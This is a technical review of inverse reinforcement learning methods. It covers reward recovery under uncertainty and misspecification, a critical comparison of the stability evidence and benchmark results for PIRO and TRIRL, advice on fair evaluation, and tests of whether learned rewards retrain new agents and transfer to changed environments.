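Ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the data include rewards, has the same problem with value estimates. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual remedy, called pessimism, which subtracts a penalty that grows with the uncertainty of each estimate. Suppose one action has an average reward of 1.4 over 100 trials and another earned 2 in its only trial. With a penalty of 2/√n after n trials, the scores are 1.2 and 0, so the algorithm chooses the well-tested action. According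 to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), pessimism lets an algorithm compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover other policies poorly.

In IRL, the reward is also uncertain. *CLARE* (2023) learns it conservatively from offline data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh et al., 2026) penalizes rewards that make unseen actions look optimal. The penalty requires a state's value to exceed the value of any action that no demonstrator took there. This stops a learner from relying on values extrapolated too high for unseen actions, but it also rules out rewards under which an unseen action really is better.

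### Experts who fall short

The soft-optimal model allows for random mistakes, but an expert can also make the same mistake every time. Kim and colleagues address this by asking for an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. Among the rewards consistent with all the limits, they choose the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a poor baseline policy, such as a random one.

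For L and R, Kim and colleagues would require rewards that are non-negative and sum to one. If the 80% expert falls short of the optimum by at most 0.1, r(L) must lie between 0.4375 and 0.75. Some of these rewards favour R, but comparing the expert with a coin-tossing baseline selects 0.75. If the true rewards are 1 and 0, the expert falls short by 0.2, so a limit of 0.1 excludes them. With a limit of 0.2, the method would select them. The method replaces an assumption about how experts err with one about how much reward they lose. Where that loss is unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a loose limit and tightening it while monitoring performance on separate data.

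Several poor demonstrators can be enough if they are poor in different ways. Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards make the truly optimal policy nearly optimal if, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's limit rules it out. This requires fairly tight limits. The experiment used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals. In the first setting, each demonstrator knew how to use only one of them. In the second, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the recovered reward, so lower is better.

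| What the demonstrators know | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One portal each | Kim and colleagues | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| One more portal each time | Kim and colleagues | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| One more portal each time | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

When each of 20 demonstrators specializes in a different portal, 19 of them ignore any given portal, so pooling their choices makes using it look undesirable. The maximum-entropy baseline used the same temperature for every demonstrator, so it could not give more weight to the better ones in the second setting. Kim and colleagues' method also used a single limit, 0.1, for all demonstrators. The test closely matches the conditions of their theorems, so it shows that the mechanism works but not how often real demonstrators have such complementary skills.

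### A wrong model of the expert

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how far the expert can depart from the assumed model before the recovered reward becomes misleading. They measure the error with a distance that ignores shaping and scale. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. By this measure, a wrong entropy weight causes no error.

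However, they also prove that no model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including the soft-optimal model, is robust to every small error in the observed policy. For example, the soft-optimal model chooses L 51% of the time if L's reward is 0.04 higher than R's, and 49% of the time if it is 0.04 lower, so a small error can reverse the inferred preference. This is a worst case, since reversing the preference inferred from the 80% expert would take an error of more than 30 percentage points. Fixing the overall size of the rewards doesn't remove the problem, because the difference between them can still be small, as with 0.72 and 0.68.

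A wrong discount factor can also cause large errors. Suppose leaving B gives a reward of 200, taking L gives −178.614, and γ is 0.9. L is then worth −178.614 + 0.9 × 200 = 1.386, and the expert picks it 80% of the time. A learner that is given the reward for leaving B but assumes γ = 0.91 infers a reward of −180.614 for L. A new agent with this inferred reward and the true discount factor would value L at −0.614 and pick it only 35% of the time. If leaving B gave 2 instead of 200, the same mistake would lower L's share only to 79.7%. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in γ, however small, can produce a large error for some reward, and a similar theorem covers errors in the transition probabilities. Neither theorem shows that such rewards are common, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of these failures, provided that the true reward is still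 among them.

Some error in the model of a human expert's behaviour is unavoidable. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate cite evidence that people are sensitive to risk and discount the future hyperbolically, so that their preference between two delayed rewards can reverse as the rewards get closer. One could try to learn the model along with the reward, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate the two, even with a preference for simple explanations. In experiments published in 2021, Chan and colleagues found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the reward, but that a more accurate model reduces them.

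### What a smaller step can fix

A smaller reward step reduces the policy's lag, because the reward changes less between policy updates, and it dampens the noise from sampled gradients. It doesn't correct errors from scarce data, a wrong temperature, poor coverage or a wrong model of the expert, because these errors change the reward that the method converges to. For example, if nine of ten recorded choices are L, an algorithm that improves the likelihood at every step will converge to a reward difference of 2.20, whatever the true difference is.

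Small steps can also make such an error harder to notice. When all ten choices are L, dual ascent with a step size of one reaches a difference of 3.0 after ten updates and about 7.6 after 1,000. With steps a tenth as long, it needs roughly ten times as many updates to reach the same difference. A short run would therefore end with a plausible value that depends mostly on when training stopped.

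## How is stability measured, and do the comparisons hold up?

Researchers use the word "stable" for at least five properties of training: the objective never falls from one update to the next; the learning curve is smooth; runs with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) end with similar returns; the result hardly depends on the hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training); and the learner keeps its best performance. A learner that picks L half the time and never changes has all five properties but has learned nothing, so a claim of stability means little without a measure of performance.

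The evidence for PIRO and TRIRL covers these properties unevenly.

| Property | PIRO | TRIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Objective never falls | Proved for TRRO with exact policies | Proved for small enough steps, measured in a grid world |
| Smooth learning curves | Average curves on nine tasks | Average curves on eight tasks, and every run on the ant |
| Small spread across seeds | Five runs, no spread in the main table | 20 runs, with spreads and intervals |
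| Tolerance of hyperparameters | Three settings of the penalty | Four settings, including classifier updates |
| No late collapse | Only as far as the curves show it | Only as far as the curves show it |

The learning curves plot the return under the task's true reward, which neither guarantee covers. The likelihood of the expert's choices can rise while the return falls, as it does for a learner that starts out picking L too often. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) reports a benchmark case in which one modification to f-IRL, tested on a simulated walker, improved the divergence that f-IRL minimises, but the learner did not achieve a good return. Neither a smooth return curve nor a dip in one therefore shows whether the objective ever fell.

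Chen and colleagues also use "stability" more loosely. They trained PIRO on annotated videos of meerkats in a zoo and compared how often real and simulated animals moved between zones of the enclosure. PIRO had the lowest error, with AIRL and IQ-Learn somewhat higher. The researchers cite this as evidence of "learning stability", but final error measures accuracy rather than stability.

Whether the results show a late collapse depends on when researchers measure the score. If a run peaks at a return of 5,000 and ends at 2,000, reporting only its best score would hide the drop. In *f-IRL* (2020), Ni and colleagues averaged over the last 10% of training, which would show such a drop. Zeng and colleagues trained each method until it converged and then averaged 20 trajectories, but a run that keeps oscillating has no natural stopping point. Dividing the final return by the best one would measure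 collapse directly.

### What can five runs show?

The number of runs matters most for rare failures. If a method fails in one run out of ten, there is a 59% chance that five runs will show no failures, and a 12% chance that 20 runs will show none. More runs also make the average more precise. If the results follow a bell curve, a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.24 standard deviations on either side of the average with five runs, and 0.47 with 20.

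These intervals are for one method on one task. To summarise many tasks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the interquartile mean, which pools the rescaled scores from all runs and tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For eight scores of 0.02, 0.5, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and 3.0, the ordinary mean is 0.99, mostly because of the 3.0, while the interquartile mean is 0.85. Outliers also have little effect on the median, but it varies more from one set of runs to another.

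They estimate the uncertainty with a stratified bootstrap. The program draws runs at random from those completed, allowing repeats and keeping the number per task fixed, and recalculates the summary. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. However, if none of the five runs failed, no resample will contain a failure.

Agarwal and colleagues checked this procedure on 26 Atari games, using 100 or more runs per algorithm. The intervals were reliable with about ten runs per game and too narrow with three. On a set of simulated control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones their inventors claimed to have beaten. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a single-task example in which about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for an accurate average. The number of runs needed varies by experiment,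 but five is few when the differences are small.

### PIRO's results

Chen and colleagues compared PIRO with 12 other methods on nine tasks, with five runs each. The learner had ten expert trajectories for the pen task, in which a robot hand turns a pen, and one for each of the other tasks. In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot navigates a maze. The table shows average returns.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | ML-IRL | Best method other than PIRO | PIRO |
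|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 997 | 5,383 | 5,383 (ML-IRL) | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 508 | 5,573 | 5,573 (ML-IRL) | 5,955 |
| Walker | 5,525 | 4,158 | 4,795 | 4,795 (ML-IRL) | 5,644 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,536 | 3,316 | 3,536 (GAIL) | 3,362 |
| Half-cheetah | 12,266 | 1,299 | 11,873 | 11,873 (ML-IRL) | 12,587 |
| AntMaze, small | 35.6 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 11.9 (HyPE) | 25.7 |
| AntMaze, medium | 26.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 3.4 (IQ-Learn and one other) | 9.4 |
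| AntMaze, large | 11.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.4 (AIRL) | 8.8 |
| Pen | 1,063 | −9 | −251 | 44 (cloning) | 254 |

PIRO outperforms the other methods on every task except Hopper, where GAIL and IQ-Learn beat it. It far outperforms them in the mazes and on the pen, but reaches only 35% of the expert's return in the medium maze and 24% on the pen. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PIRO's curves fluctuate in the mazes.

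On the five locomotion tasks, PIRO averages 101% of the expert's return and ML-IRL 93%. Choosing the best adversarial method separately for each task gives an average of 62%. ML-IRL therefore achieves most of PIRO's lead over adversarial methods without any trust region.

A return above the expert's shows that the learner behaves differently from the expert in a way the task happens to reward, not that it imitates the expert better. PIRO's return on the humanoid, at 108% of the expert's, is an example.

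The remaining difference between PIRO and ML-IRL is hard to judge without knowing the spread between runs. On the ant task, the difference is 585 points. If each method's runs had a standard deviation of 250, the 95% interval for the difference would be 220 to 949, which would show a clear advantage. With a standard deviation of 500, the interval would be −144 to 1,314, which includes zero. Twenty runs of each method would narrow this second interval to 265 to 905.

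The consistency across tasks is better evidence. PIRO scores higher than ML-IRL on all nine, which would happen once in 512 times if each comparison were a coin toss. The PIRO program probably performs better than the ML-IRL program under these conditions. But the published settings allow only one reward step per iteration, and the printed penalty has no effect on a single step, so the table can't show that the trust region is the reason.

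An iteration takes 96 to 178 seconds for PIRO, depending on the task, and 93 to 166 seconds for ML-IRL, compared with 3 to 14 for GAIL and 5 to 8 for AIRL. Chen and colleagues attribute PIRO's higher running time to its controlled reward updates, but ML-IRL is nearly as slow without them. The methods do different amounts of work per iteration, so these times don't show which one reaches a given return first. Chen and colleagues argue that PIRO's faster convergence makes up for the extra time, though they also note that Discriminator-Actor-Critic needs fewer environment steps on the half-cheetah.

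The sensitivity tests varied only the penalty's settings, so the reward's learning rate and the amount of policy training per reward step stayed fixed. Those two settings limit the reward step when the penalty is inactive, and ML-IRL's convergence theory depends on them. A test of PIRO's robustness should vary them first.

### Baselines that barely learned

Several scores in Chen and colleagues' full table look more like the results of failed runs than of weak methods. AIRL scores 13.5 on Hopper, below the roughly 25 that Diwan and colleagues measured for a random policy in a different simulator. f-IRL scores −0.7 on the half-cheetah. Discriminator-Actor-Critic scores 3,322 on Hopper, close to the expert, but −3 on the walker. Proximal point imitation learning, the earlier method closest to PIRO in approach, never exceeds 1,100 on any locomotion task.

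Zeng and colleagues tested some of the same methods on the same five locomotion tasks in 2022, also with a single expert trajectory. The table gives both sets of results as percentages of the expert's return. The 2022 ML-IRL scores are for the version whose reward depends on both state and action.

| Task | f-IRL, Zeng | f-IRL, Chen | GAIL, Zeng | GAIL, Chen | ML-IRL, Zeng | ML-IRL, Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
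| Hopper | 86% | 10% | 78% | 97% | 87% | 91% |
| Half-cheetah | 86% | 0% | 65% | 11% | 80% | 97% |
| Walker | 84% | 4% | 21% | 75% | 84% | 87% |
| Ant | 77% | 17% | 19% | 17% | 84% | 91% |
| Humanoid | 98% | 9% | 56% | 9% | 98% | 101% |

f-IRL went from nearly matching ML-IRL to learning almost nothing. A shortage of demonstrations can't explain this, because both groups used one trajectory. GAIL changed in both directions, by as much as 54 percentage points. ML-IRL did slightly better in Chen and colleagues' hands than in its inventors' own tests. This makes PIRO's advantage over ML-IRL more credible, and its advantage over f-IRL much less so.

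The cause may be that Chen and colleagues, to make the comparison fair, gave all methods the same batch sizes and number of training steps but otherwise kept each method's original hyperparameters. Hyperparameters depend on one another, so a learning rate that works with one batch size may fail with another. The range of settings that work can be narrow. In *f-IRL*, Ni and colleagues could get one adversarial baseline to work on the half-cheetah only with ten times the reward scale, half the gradient penalty and a tenth of the replay buffer that suited the other three tasks. Chen and colleagues also had no original ML-IRL settings to keep for the mazes and the pen, because Zeng and colleagues had tested only locomotion.

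Software versions are another possible cause. Chen and colleagues left out some results for Discriminator-Actor-Critic and two other methods because the code was incompatible with current versions of the tasks. Code that still runs after such a change may also behave differently. Chen and colleagues also say that they used the same demonstrations as the earlier studies, but on the half-cheetah their expert scores 12,266 and Zeng and colleagues' expert scores 5,098, so either the expert or the task must have changed.

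AIRL has a longer record of failure. Ni and colleagues rebuilt it with soft actor-critic, the policy optimiser they used for the other methods, but got it to work only on the half-cheetah, even after "tremendous tuning". Zeng and colleagues left it out of their main table after failing to tune it, and so did Zhang and colleagues in 2025. The half-cheetah is also AIRL's best locomotion task in Chen and colleagues' table, where it reaches 18% of the expert's return.

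But the original AIRL used TRPO. Diwan and colleagues ran AIRL with TRPO's successor, PPO, and 30 demonstrations. They obtained 0.68 on Hopper, where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, which corresponds to a return of about 2,400. The policy optimiser may therefore matter more here than how AIRL learns its reward. Soft actor-critic reuses old experience, and a discriminator's reward goes out of date as the learner changes. The two tests also differ in tuning and the number of demonstrations, so they don't isolate the cause.

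Even one group can get different results from the same method, as happened with IQ-Learn. In 2022 Zeng and colleagues used published IQ-Learn scores for the ant and humanoid, but not for the half-cheetah. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues, several of them from the same group, couldn't match the published half-cheetah score, so they used the published score there too. Using a published score avoids blaming a method for a failed reproduction, but the score comes from an experiment with different demonstrations and budgets.

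### TRIRL's results

Diwan and colleagues trained each method 20 times on each of eight tasks. Five were the standard locomotion tasks, and the other three used simulations of two commercial robots: one task for the four-legged Go2, and separate walking and running tasks for the humanoid G1. The learner had 30 expert trajectories for each task except the G1 ones. For those it had motion-capture recordings of people, about 35 of walking and nine of running, which contain movements but no actions. They tuned every method separately for each task.

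| Method | Interquartile mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TRIRL | 0.788 | 0.779 to 0.797 |
| TRIRL with a simple penalty | 0.629 | 0.579 to 0.680 |
| GAIL | 0.330 | 0.273 to 0.387 |
| LS-IQ | 0.180 | 0.149 to 0.213 |
| AIRL | 0.169 | 0.147 to 0.193 |
| AMP | 0.117 | 0.099 to 0.142 |
| NEAR | 0.099 | 0.082 to 0.118 |

AMP is a variant of GAIL that uses a squared error, and NEAR learns a fixed reward from the demonstrations before any policy training. TRIRL scores 0.788 and GAIL scores 0.330, which is the 2.4-fold gain that Diwan and colleagues report. The intervals are far apart, so chance differences between runs can't explain the gain.

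However, the intervals don't account for the choice of tasks or the quality of the tuning. The interquartile mean can also hide success on a few tasks. A method that matched the expert on two of the eight tasks and scored zero on the other six would have an ordinary mean of 0.25 but an interquartile mean of zero, because the calculation discards the top quarter of scores, which would be those two successes. The factor of 2.4 therefore describes these eight tasks and isn't a reliable guide to the improvement on others.

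Diwan and colleagues' baselines probably got a fairer test than most of PIRO's. The team rebuilt the methods in the main comparison in one software framework and gave them all a learned reward for the end of an episode, as Discriminator-Actor-Critic does. Three members of the team had also worked on LS-IQ and two on NEAR, so they knew those baselines well. They attribute part of NEAR's low score to the small number of demonstrations, since NEAR needs more of them than the other methods do.

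LS-IQ depends on soft actor-critic, which gains little from running thousands of simulations in parallel. The usual version took 12 to 18 hours, eight to ten times the average for the other methods. As a compromise, Diwan and colleagues retuned it for parallel simulation and found that it reached a similar maximum performance.

Successor feature matching, trained until convergence with the official code, scored 1.07 on the half-cheetah, slightly above TRIRL's 1.05. It scored well below TRIRL on the other four locomotion tasks, including the ant (0.36 against 1.00) and Hopper (0.56 against 0.81).

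In another comparison, which mainly tests the learned rewards, TRIRL scores lower than AIRL on Hopper, 0.49 to 0.68. The TRIRL version used there appears to be one whose reward is a weighted sum of learned features. The main version scores 0.81 on Hopper, which is higher than AIRL's score. The result is a reason for caution about the feature-based variant, but it also shows that a well-tuned adversarial method can do better on an individual task.

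Diwan and colleagues give more direct evidence of stability than Chen and colleagues do. In their plots of every run on the ant, TRIRL's returns rose almost steadily, while GAIL's fluctuated throughout. TRIRL tolerated changes in the reward step on the walker as well as on the ant, with the return falling only from 0.75 to 0.68 as ε rose from 0.01 to 0.99. But the published sensitivity tests for TRIRL, like those for PIRO, leave out the setting most likely to matter. For TRIRL, that setting is the limit on the policy step, which largely controls how far TRIRL moves. Diwan and colleagues warn that training may fail to converge if this limit is very loose and may take far too long if it is very tight.

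TRIRL also used more graphics memory than GAIL, an average of 7.6 gigabytes compared with 1.1, mainly because it stores old classifiers.

### No direct comparison yet

Diwan and colleagues did not compare TRIRL with PIRO or ML-IRL, and PIRO was tested before TRIRL. We can't tell from the published scores whether TRIRL or PIRO is better. On the humanoid, TRIRL's score of 0.92 corresponds to a return of about 6,830, which is higher than PIRO's 5,955. But PIRO exceeds its expert's return of 5,501, while TRIRL falls short of its expert's 7,405. The experts differ even more on the half-cheetah, with returns of 5,050 for TRIRL's and 12,266 for PIRO's. The two methods were also tested with different demonstrations, simulators and policy optimisers.

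No independent replication of either method appears to have been published by December 2026. The closest opportunity was the 2026 paper on LFIRL, with the same first author as PIRO. Chen and colleagues compared LFIRL with eight other methods, using five runs each and the same step budget and number of demonstrations. They cited PIRO but didn't test it.

When they compared learned rewards with the true ones, AIRL was about as accurate as ML-IRL and much faster, taking 4.8 hours on the pen task while ML-IRL took 18.5. In the PIRO paper, both methods had failed on that task, and AIRL had done worse. The two papers measure different things, and a reward can correlate well with the true one even if the policy trained alongside it performs badly. But the ranking depends too much on the measure and the experimental conditions to show that non-adversarial methods are better in general.

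ML-IRL has the strongest evidence of independent confirmation. Chen and colleagues' PIRO experiments reproduced its strong locomotion results with one trajectory in five new runs, even though the tests were designed to show that another method was better.

### How to run a fair test

A fair test would train PIRO, TRIRL, ML-IRL, f-IRL, AIRL and a modern version of GAIL on the same expert demonstrations. It would run each method with one trajectory per task and again with 30, because the two published benchmarks use different numbers of trajectories and the ranking might change with the number.

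Before the main comparison, each method should reproduce a result from its own paper. If f-IRL can't reach roughly 86% of the expert's return on Hopper under its paper's conditions, the implementation is faulty and its scores on new tasks have no value. This check would have caught most of the doubtful entries in PIRO's table.

Every method, including the new one, should then get the same tuning budget, such as 30 combinations of settings per task. Diwan and colleagues list the ranges in which they found good values, which isn't enough to tell how much tuning each method received. The final scores should come from new seeds, so that a setting that was lucky during tuning gains no advantage. It would also help to run each method with one set of hyperparameters for all tasks. Someone using IRL in practice has no true reward to compare settings against, so a method that needs separate tuning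 for every task may be much less useful than its best scores suggest.

Environment steps need careful counting. In *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, each iteration on the plots stands for 5,000 steps of policy training, but the reward update uses another 10,000 that the axis leaves out, so the true amount of interaction is three times what the plots show. The size of the step budget also matters. Diwan and colleagues ran the ant task for about 30 million steps, whereas Ni and colleagues needed only 3 million to train an expert with soft actor-critic. A short budget favours methods that reuse experience, and a long one favours methods that work well with many parallel simulations, so the test should report results at several budgets and the total running time.

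Researchers should run each method at least 20 times per task and publish the score of every run, including those that crashed or never learned. They should report the share of runs that failed, the final return as a fraction of the best return, and the spread between seeds. In small environments where the exact likelihood or divergence is computable, they could also count how many updates made it worse, which is the only one of these measurements that tests the monotonic guarantees.

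## Does a recovered reward work for a new agent or in a changed environment?

On the simulated Hopper robot, AIRL imitated the expert better than TRIRL, scoring 0.68 to TRIRL's 0.49, but its learned reward worked less well for training new agents. When Diwan and colleagues froze both rewards and trained new agents on them from scratch, the agents scored 0.12 with AIRL's reward and 0.36 with TRIRL's.

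An imitation score doesn't show whether a recovered reward can train a new agent, because it measures a policy that trained alongside the reward. That policy learned from many successive versions of the reward, so it can end up close to the expert even if a new agent could learn nothing from the final version. GAIL's reward is the extreme case, since it is flat once the learner matches the expert.

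### Testing the reward itself

The retraining test freezes the recovered reward and trains a new agent on it in the original environment. The transfer test does the same in an environment with changed dynamics. In benchmarks where the true reward is known, one can also compare the recovered reward with it directly.

The table shows the results of these tests on the two-state example, in which L leads from A to B, every other action ends the episode, and the expert picks L 80% of the time. In the transfer test, L ends the episode too. The last column gives the correlation with the original reward over the three actions.

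| Learned reward | L | R | Leaving B | Retraining: share of L | Transfer: share of L | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 1.386 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| The shaped reward | −0.414 | 0 | 2 | 80% | 40% | −0.63 |
| The advantage | −0.223 | −1.609 | 0 | 80% | 80% | 0.39 |
| States only | 0 | 0 | 1.540 | 80% | 50% | −0.50 |
| LFIRL's rule | 0.239 | −0.954 | 0.215 | 80% | 77% | 0.52 |
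| GAIL's final reward | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 65% | 50% | undefined |

Only GAIL's reward fails the retraining test. The other rewards differ from the original by potential shaping, which no test in the original environment can detect. Retraining is still useful because it exposes rewards that are wrong in states the final policy no longer visits.

A transfer test can detect shaping. Suppose a method learned the true reward plus shaping by a potential Φ, and stored the result as a number for each state and action. In a new environment, that number equals the true reward, plus harmless shaping, plus an error:

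error(s, a) = γ · (average of Φ(s′) in the old environment − average of Φ(s′) in the new one)

For the shaped reward, Φ is −2 in B and 0 at the end of the episode, so the error for L is 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8, which turns 1.386 into −0.414. The formula also implies that some transfer tests are much easier than others. If Φ varies smoothly, moving each next state slightly causes only a small error, but blocking a corridor can cause a large one.

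Plain correlation is a poor measure of reward recovery, since it gives −0.63 to a reward that explains the expert perfectly. EPIC, a distance that Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, first removes shaping by adjusting each reward using averages over a fixed distribution of states and actions. It then computes √((1 − correlation)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the result. EPIC doesn't use the transition probabilities, so a distance of zero is also informative about other environments, provided that the distribution covers them. The drawback is that EPIC also counts transitions that can never happen.

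STARC, a family of distances that Joar Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the environment's real transitions. One version replaces each reward with the advantage of every action over a fixed policy and then rescales the result. With a policy that picks L and R equally often, the first five rewards in the table all become 0.693 for L, −0.693 for R and 0 for leaving B before rescaling. GAIL's reward becomes 0.312, −0.312 and 0, which is the same after rescaling, so all six are at distance zero from one another. STARC distances give upper and lower bounds on how much return an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward, but only in the environment used for the calculation. The shaped reward will still fail once L ends the episode, despite its distance of zero in the original environment.

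### When does behaviour determine the reward?

Kang presents a theorem that Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in economics in 2002 and Cao and colleagues restated for IRL in 2021. For given transition probabilities and a given discount factor, two rewards produce the same soft-optimal policy exactly when they differ by a shaping term. More demonstrations from the same environment can't distinguish between such rewards, so recovering the reward requires an extra condition that rules out every potential Φ except a constant.

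Economists usually fix the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. In John Rust's 1987 model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost the model takes as given. If two rewards agree on every anchor action, the shaping between them must leave those actions' rewards unchanged:

Φ(s) = γ · (average of Φ(s′) after the anchor action)

The largest absolute value of Φ is then at most γ times itself, so Φ is zero everywhere. The calculation also requires the transition probabilities, and the expert must take the anchor action often enough for its probability to be measurable.

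Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That is true when the aim is to explain behaviour in one environment, but a wrong anchor value becomes a substantive error when the environment changes. If the user assumes that leaving B is worth 2 when it is really worth 0, the method recovers the shaped reward, which halves the share of L in the transfer test.

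AIRL tries to do without known values by restricting the form of the reward. It splits its learned function into a reward g and a potential h. In Kang's version of the proof, the true reward and g depend only on the state, each action has a single possible outcome, and the learned function equals the expert's log-probabilities exactly. Let δ be the error in g and Δ the difference between h and the true soft value V. Subtracting the true equation from the learned one leaves

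δ(s) = Δ(s) − γΔ(s′)

for every state s′ that some action reaches from s. The left side is the same for all actions, so Δ must be equal at all the states one step away from s. If such links connect all the states, Δ is a constant c, and g is correct apart from an added (1 − γ)c. That constant matters only if episodes differ in length.

Each condition rules out a particular failure:

- If g may depend on the action, then so may δ, and every shaped reward fits again. If g is restricted to states but the expert cares about the action, the reward for choosing L moves to state B, and a new agent becomes indifferent to L once L no longer leads there.
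- If the links don't connect all the states, each group of states can have its own constant. On a chessboard where every move goes to a neighbouring square, black squares lead only to white ones and white only to black. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 0.9 from every white one changes nothing for an agent that has to keep moving. A new agent that can stand still would collect an extra 1 per step by staying on a black square.
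- A state that no action leads to is also a problem. In the two-state example nothing leads to A, so g(A) could be 0 or 100. The choice becomes important if a new environment has a way back to A.
- If outcomes are random, h(s′) changes with luck while the expert's log-probability doesn't, so an exact fit may be impossible. Kang discusses a repair by Zhan, Wu and colleagues that uses the average of h over next states, but this still leaves some ambiguity. Suppose one action always leads to C, and another leads to D or E with equal probability. Errors of 0 in C, 1 in D and −1 in E have the same average after both actions, so behaviour in that state can't reveal them.
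- If training stops before the learner matches the expert, the learned function describes an unfinished contest and the proof doesn't apply.

Demonstrations from several environments can replace assumptions about the form of the reward. In 2016 Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that a learner free to choose the transition probabilities can recover everything about the reward that behaviour can reveal, using only a small number of experiments. In the two-state example, let d be the reward for L minus the reward for R, and x the reward for leaving B. The original record shows that d + 0.9x = 1.386. If L ends the episode in a second environment, the choices there depend on d alone. If the expert chooses L 80% of the time, then d = 1.386 and x = 0. If the expert chooses it 40% of the time, then d = −0.414 and x = 2. The two records together determine the value of B, even though nobody visits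 B in the second environment. The second record would add nothing if L still led to B, and it would be misleading if the expert hadn't noticed the change or wanted something different in the new environment.

None of these arguments depends on how a method was trained. For example, AIRL's proof starts from the expert's log-probabilities, which an ordinary classifier could also estimate.

TRIRL imposes no such condition, and Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity remains. TRIRL's formula, β times the log density ratio, still selects one reward at the exact solution. For large β, the average product of this reward and any shaping term over the expert's visits is close to zero, because both policies start from the same states and follow the same transitions. This reward therefore has the smallest average square of all rewards that explain the expert's behavior. LFIRL applies nearly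 the same rule by design. The rule is convenient, but there is no reason to expect an expert's true reward to satisfy it.

### New agents and new dynamics

Retraining failures were known before the recent non-adversarial methods appeared. McKinney and colleagues reported in 2023 that rewards learned from preferences can fail to train new agents, even when the policy trained alongside them does well. The severity depended on the design of the reward model and the mix of trajectories in its training data. In 2024, the EvIL paper reported that modern imitation methods often recover rewards that produce policies far weaker than the expert, even in the environment where the demonstrations came from. Combining several reward models and slightly changing the training objective improved both retraining and transfer. The paper also added a learned shaping term, because some rewards took a very long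 time to optimise.

In the most direct recent test, Diwan and colleagues froze each learned reward and used it to train new PPO agents with new random seeds. For the transfer tests, they flipped a maze, shortened and disabled the ant's front legs, and ran the half-cheetah in a 5-metre-per-second headwind or Martian gravity. NEAR's reward is fixed in advance, so its training and retraining scores are the same by definition.

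| Task | Test | TRIRL | AIRL | NEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Maze | Original training | 1.03 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| | Retraining | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| | Flipped maze | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Ant | Original training | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| | Retraining | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| | Disabled legs | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Half-cheetah | Original training | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| | Retraining | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
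| | Headwind | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| | Martian gravity | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| Hopper | Original training | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| | Retraining | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

TRIRL has the highest score in every retraining and transfer test. The flipped maze result is the most convincing, because a reward that had only stored the expert's route would lead the agent the wrong way. Under Martian gravity, TRIRL's reward is of little use. Its score of 0.30 corresponds to a return of about 940, compared with 4,100 for an expert trained there.

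The ant's score fell from 0.91 to 0.63 on retraining. According to TRIRL's theory, the original policy is already optimal for the learned reward, so a new agent that fully optimised that reward should do about as well. Either the learned reward is too high for some behaviour that the original policy had stopped trying, or PPO didn't find the best policy for that reward. Comparing the two policies' returns under the learned reward could distinguish these explanations, but Diwan and colleagues did not report that comparison. If the new agent earned more learned reward but less true reward, that would show that the learned reward overvalues some behaviour.

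Surprisingly, the same reward worked better on the ant with disabled legs than on the intact ant. Converted back to raw returns, the new agents' scores were about 3,900 with disabled legs and 3,430 with all four working. AIRL also scored higher on the disabled ant, at 0.42 compared with 0.10. Perhaps the intact ant has more ways to earn the learned reward without walking like the expert. In any case, the 0.89 can't be taken simply as evidence that the reward held up in a harder test.

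The AIRL results contrast with those of Fu and colleagues, who introduced the maze and disabled-ant tasks. In their experiments, AIRL's state-only reward transferred, but its action-dependent reward did not. Diwan and colleagues describe both versions of AIRL but don't say which one they tested. They report that only a fraction of the AIRL and NEAR runs reached any meaningful performance, and AIRL's score in the flipped maze averaged 0.06 with a spread of 0.64. AIRL reached only 0.45 in the original maze, far from the exact match that its theorem requires. Its failure to transfer is therefore evidence about how AIRL performs in practice and doesn't contradict the theorem.

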